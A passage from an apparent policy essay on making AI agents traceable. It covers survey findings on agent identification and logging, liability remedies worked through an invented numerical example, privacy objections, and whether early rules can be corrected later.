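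For 21 of the 30 agents, the paper found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven publish stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that let websites recognise them. Six use strings like Chrome's and home or local addresses, so that their visits resemble a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, which lets a website check where it came from.

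Records of what agents do are somewhat more common. Ten agents show their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions, and another six show a summary of their reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a limit. These figures are weak evidence of what a court could obtain, because a company may show a user a trace without keeping a log of it for years.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, so the companies may do more than they publish. The thirty products are also prominent ones, not a random sample of all agents. DataDome says that 80 per cent of AI agents do not properly identify themselves, but it sells bot-detection software and the figure helps to advertise it. The Index is the better source, and it supports the narrower conclusion that many leading developers had not documented any way for outsiders to recognise their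 agents.

Developers may leave agents unlabelled because websites would block them, because no common standard exists or because labelling costs money, so the Index doesn't confirm the invented example, in which no developer wants an identifier. No published study appears to measure how liability rules affect whether developers make their agents traceable. The Index can't measure this because it describes practice before California's section 1714.46 came into force and almost a year before the new EU product liability rules, but it could serve as a baseline. A later study might compare the logs that developers keep for European and American customers, though it would have to separate the effect of liability from that of the EU's other rules on AI.

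### Three remedies

If a legislature required agents to carry identifiers, the developer in the invented example would have to choose between the first two rows of the table. The developer would leave out the log under the proof rule, saving 300,000 dollars, and keep it under the presumption rule, saving 400,000. A duty to identify agents therefore works better with a presumption or a separate duty to keep logs.

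Chan and colleagues oppose requiring every agent to have an ID because IDs bring burdens and risks. They would start with agents that make large financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a slower rate. People who run agents on their own computers would need a simple way to get an ID, or they would have to go through a large company. Criminals will ignore the requirement or steal somebody else's ID, so courts should not treat an ID as conclusive proof of who used an agent. An innocent user whose ID was stolen may lack the expertise to prove the theft.

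A second remedy is to penalise developers whose agents turn out to be unlabelled. A court could presume that they were at fault, but this helps only once the victim has found somebody to sue. The penalty must also make up for untraced harms. Without an identifier, half of the harms in the example go untraced, so the court would have to award double damages in the other half. The developer would then pay the same with or without an identifier under all three rules. But European courts are generally reluctant to award more than the victim lost, and the penalty would not deter a developer with few assets.

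The presumption could instead fall on the company that hosts the model. A host that couldn't identify the customer behind an agent would answer for the harm itself. Hosts would have a strong reason to keep records and check who their customers are. This would be harsh on a host that had taken care, and might push some operators towards models they can run themselves.

The third remedy is a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Under the strict rule, the legislature could halve the damages for harms by labelled agents. The developer would then pay 500,000 dollars in total with or without an identifier. An identifier would spread that money more evenly, with all 100 victims receiving 5,000 dollars each instead of 50 receiving 10,000 and the rest nothing. It would also reveal how often the agent causes harm.

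A safe harbour costs victims much more under the proof rule. A developer that builds neither feature pays only 50,000 dollars, so the law would have to cut damages by seven eighths to make building both equally cheap. The 40 victims of the developer's carelessness would then get 1,250 dollars each, and it would be better to change the rule of proof instead.

Much depends on what a developer must do to earn the protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate, which would replace insurers' scrutiny with a cruder test. *Operational Agency* (2026) prefers a defence, developed by courts case by case, for diligent developers who can show that their system's design was reasonable given its risks and benefits. This would reward good records without protecting a careless company that had only labelled its agent. The drawback is that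 a developer would not know whether it qualified until somebody sued.

In the invented example, the best combination is a mandatory identifier and a presumption of fault that a log can rebut. The developer pays $800,000 without a log and $400,000 with one, so it keeps the log and pays for exactly the harm its carelessness caused. A very careless developer might still prefer no log, so a legal duty to keep one would be safer for high-risk agents.

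### The objection from privacy

Making every agent traceable would also make its user easier to trace. Somebody might use an agent to ask about an illness, look for a divorce lawyer or report an employer's misconduct. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that a loss of anonymity, or even the threat of it, can endanger people, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. Action logs also conflict with privacy law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data.

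Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only some people may look up the owner. An agent's ID could work similarly. A trusted intermediary would hold the user's name and disclose it only on a proper request, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The hotel could then ask a court for the name, while a shop that only wanted to advertise to Ana could not. This protects her only if the intermediary keeps the data secure and the government does not abuse its access.

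If an agent's ID stays the same, websites could use it to follow the agent from one visit to the next, as they follow people with cookies, and build a profile of its user, even if the ID doesn't include the user's name. Giving the agent a new ID for each task would reduce this risk but make it harder to notice that one agent was causing trouble in many places. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies could use such profiles to rank people and unfairly deny some of them services.

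These objections are strong against a rule that every agent must reveal its user to every website, but much weaker against identifying the company that deployed the agent. The hotel needs someone it can contact, and the travel firm, which offers its agent to the public, has no comparable claim to anonymity. If a private person runs the agent herself, the law should require a good reason before anyone may learn her name.

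### Can lawmakers correct a bad rule later?

Early rules may be hard to reverse once companies have built products around them. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic, supports this concern. It lets any network announce a route to any other without verification. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that wanted to block YouTube at home accidentally announced a false route and brought the site down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recounts. A network that abandons a common protocol can lose traffic, and it may not benefit until enough others have switched.

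HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, is a counterexample. It became normal long after the web was established, without a central authority enforcing it. According to Chan and colleagues, awareness of its security benefits and joint pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations were enough. Browsers warned users about insecure sites, which gave each site a reason to change without waiting for the others.

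Like the routing protocol, agent identifiers are of little use until many websites recognise them. But nearly all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a few companies could spread a standard quickly, as the browsers did. Websites may also lose influence if they wait. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggested in 2025 that sites could attract agents to separate, identifiable channels because agents struggled with pages designed for people. Agents such as Comet's assistant can now shop through those pages, so they already have less need for separate channels.

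Logs should be easier to add later because a developer can start recording its cloud-based agent's actions with an update, without depending on other companies to adopt the same standard. The obstacle is more likely to be political, since companies that have saved money by keeping no records will oppose a duty to keep them. Liability law can also take a long time to change. The EU went 39 years without an express product liability rule for software.

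The claim about timing is therefore more convincing for identifiers than for logs, and it does not justify settling every technical detail now. A legislature could first require that victims be able to find a responsible company, then choose the form of the identifier once it is clear what works. Waiting has a drawback even if the law can change later, because a new duty to keep records cannot recreate the log of a break-in that nobody recorded.
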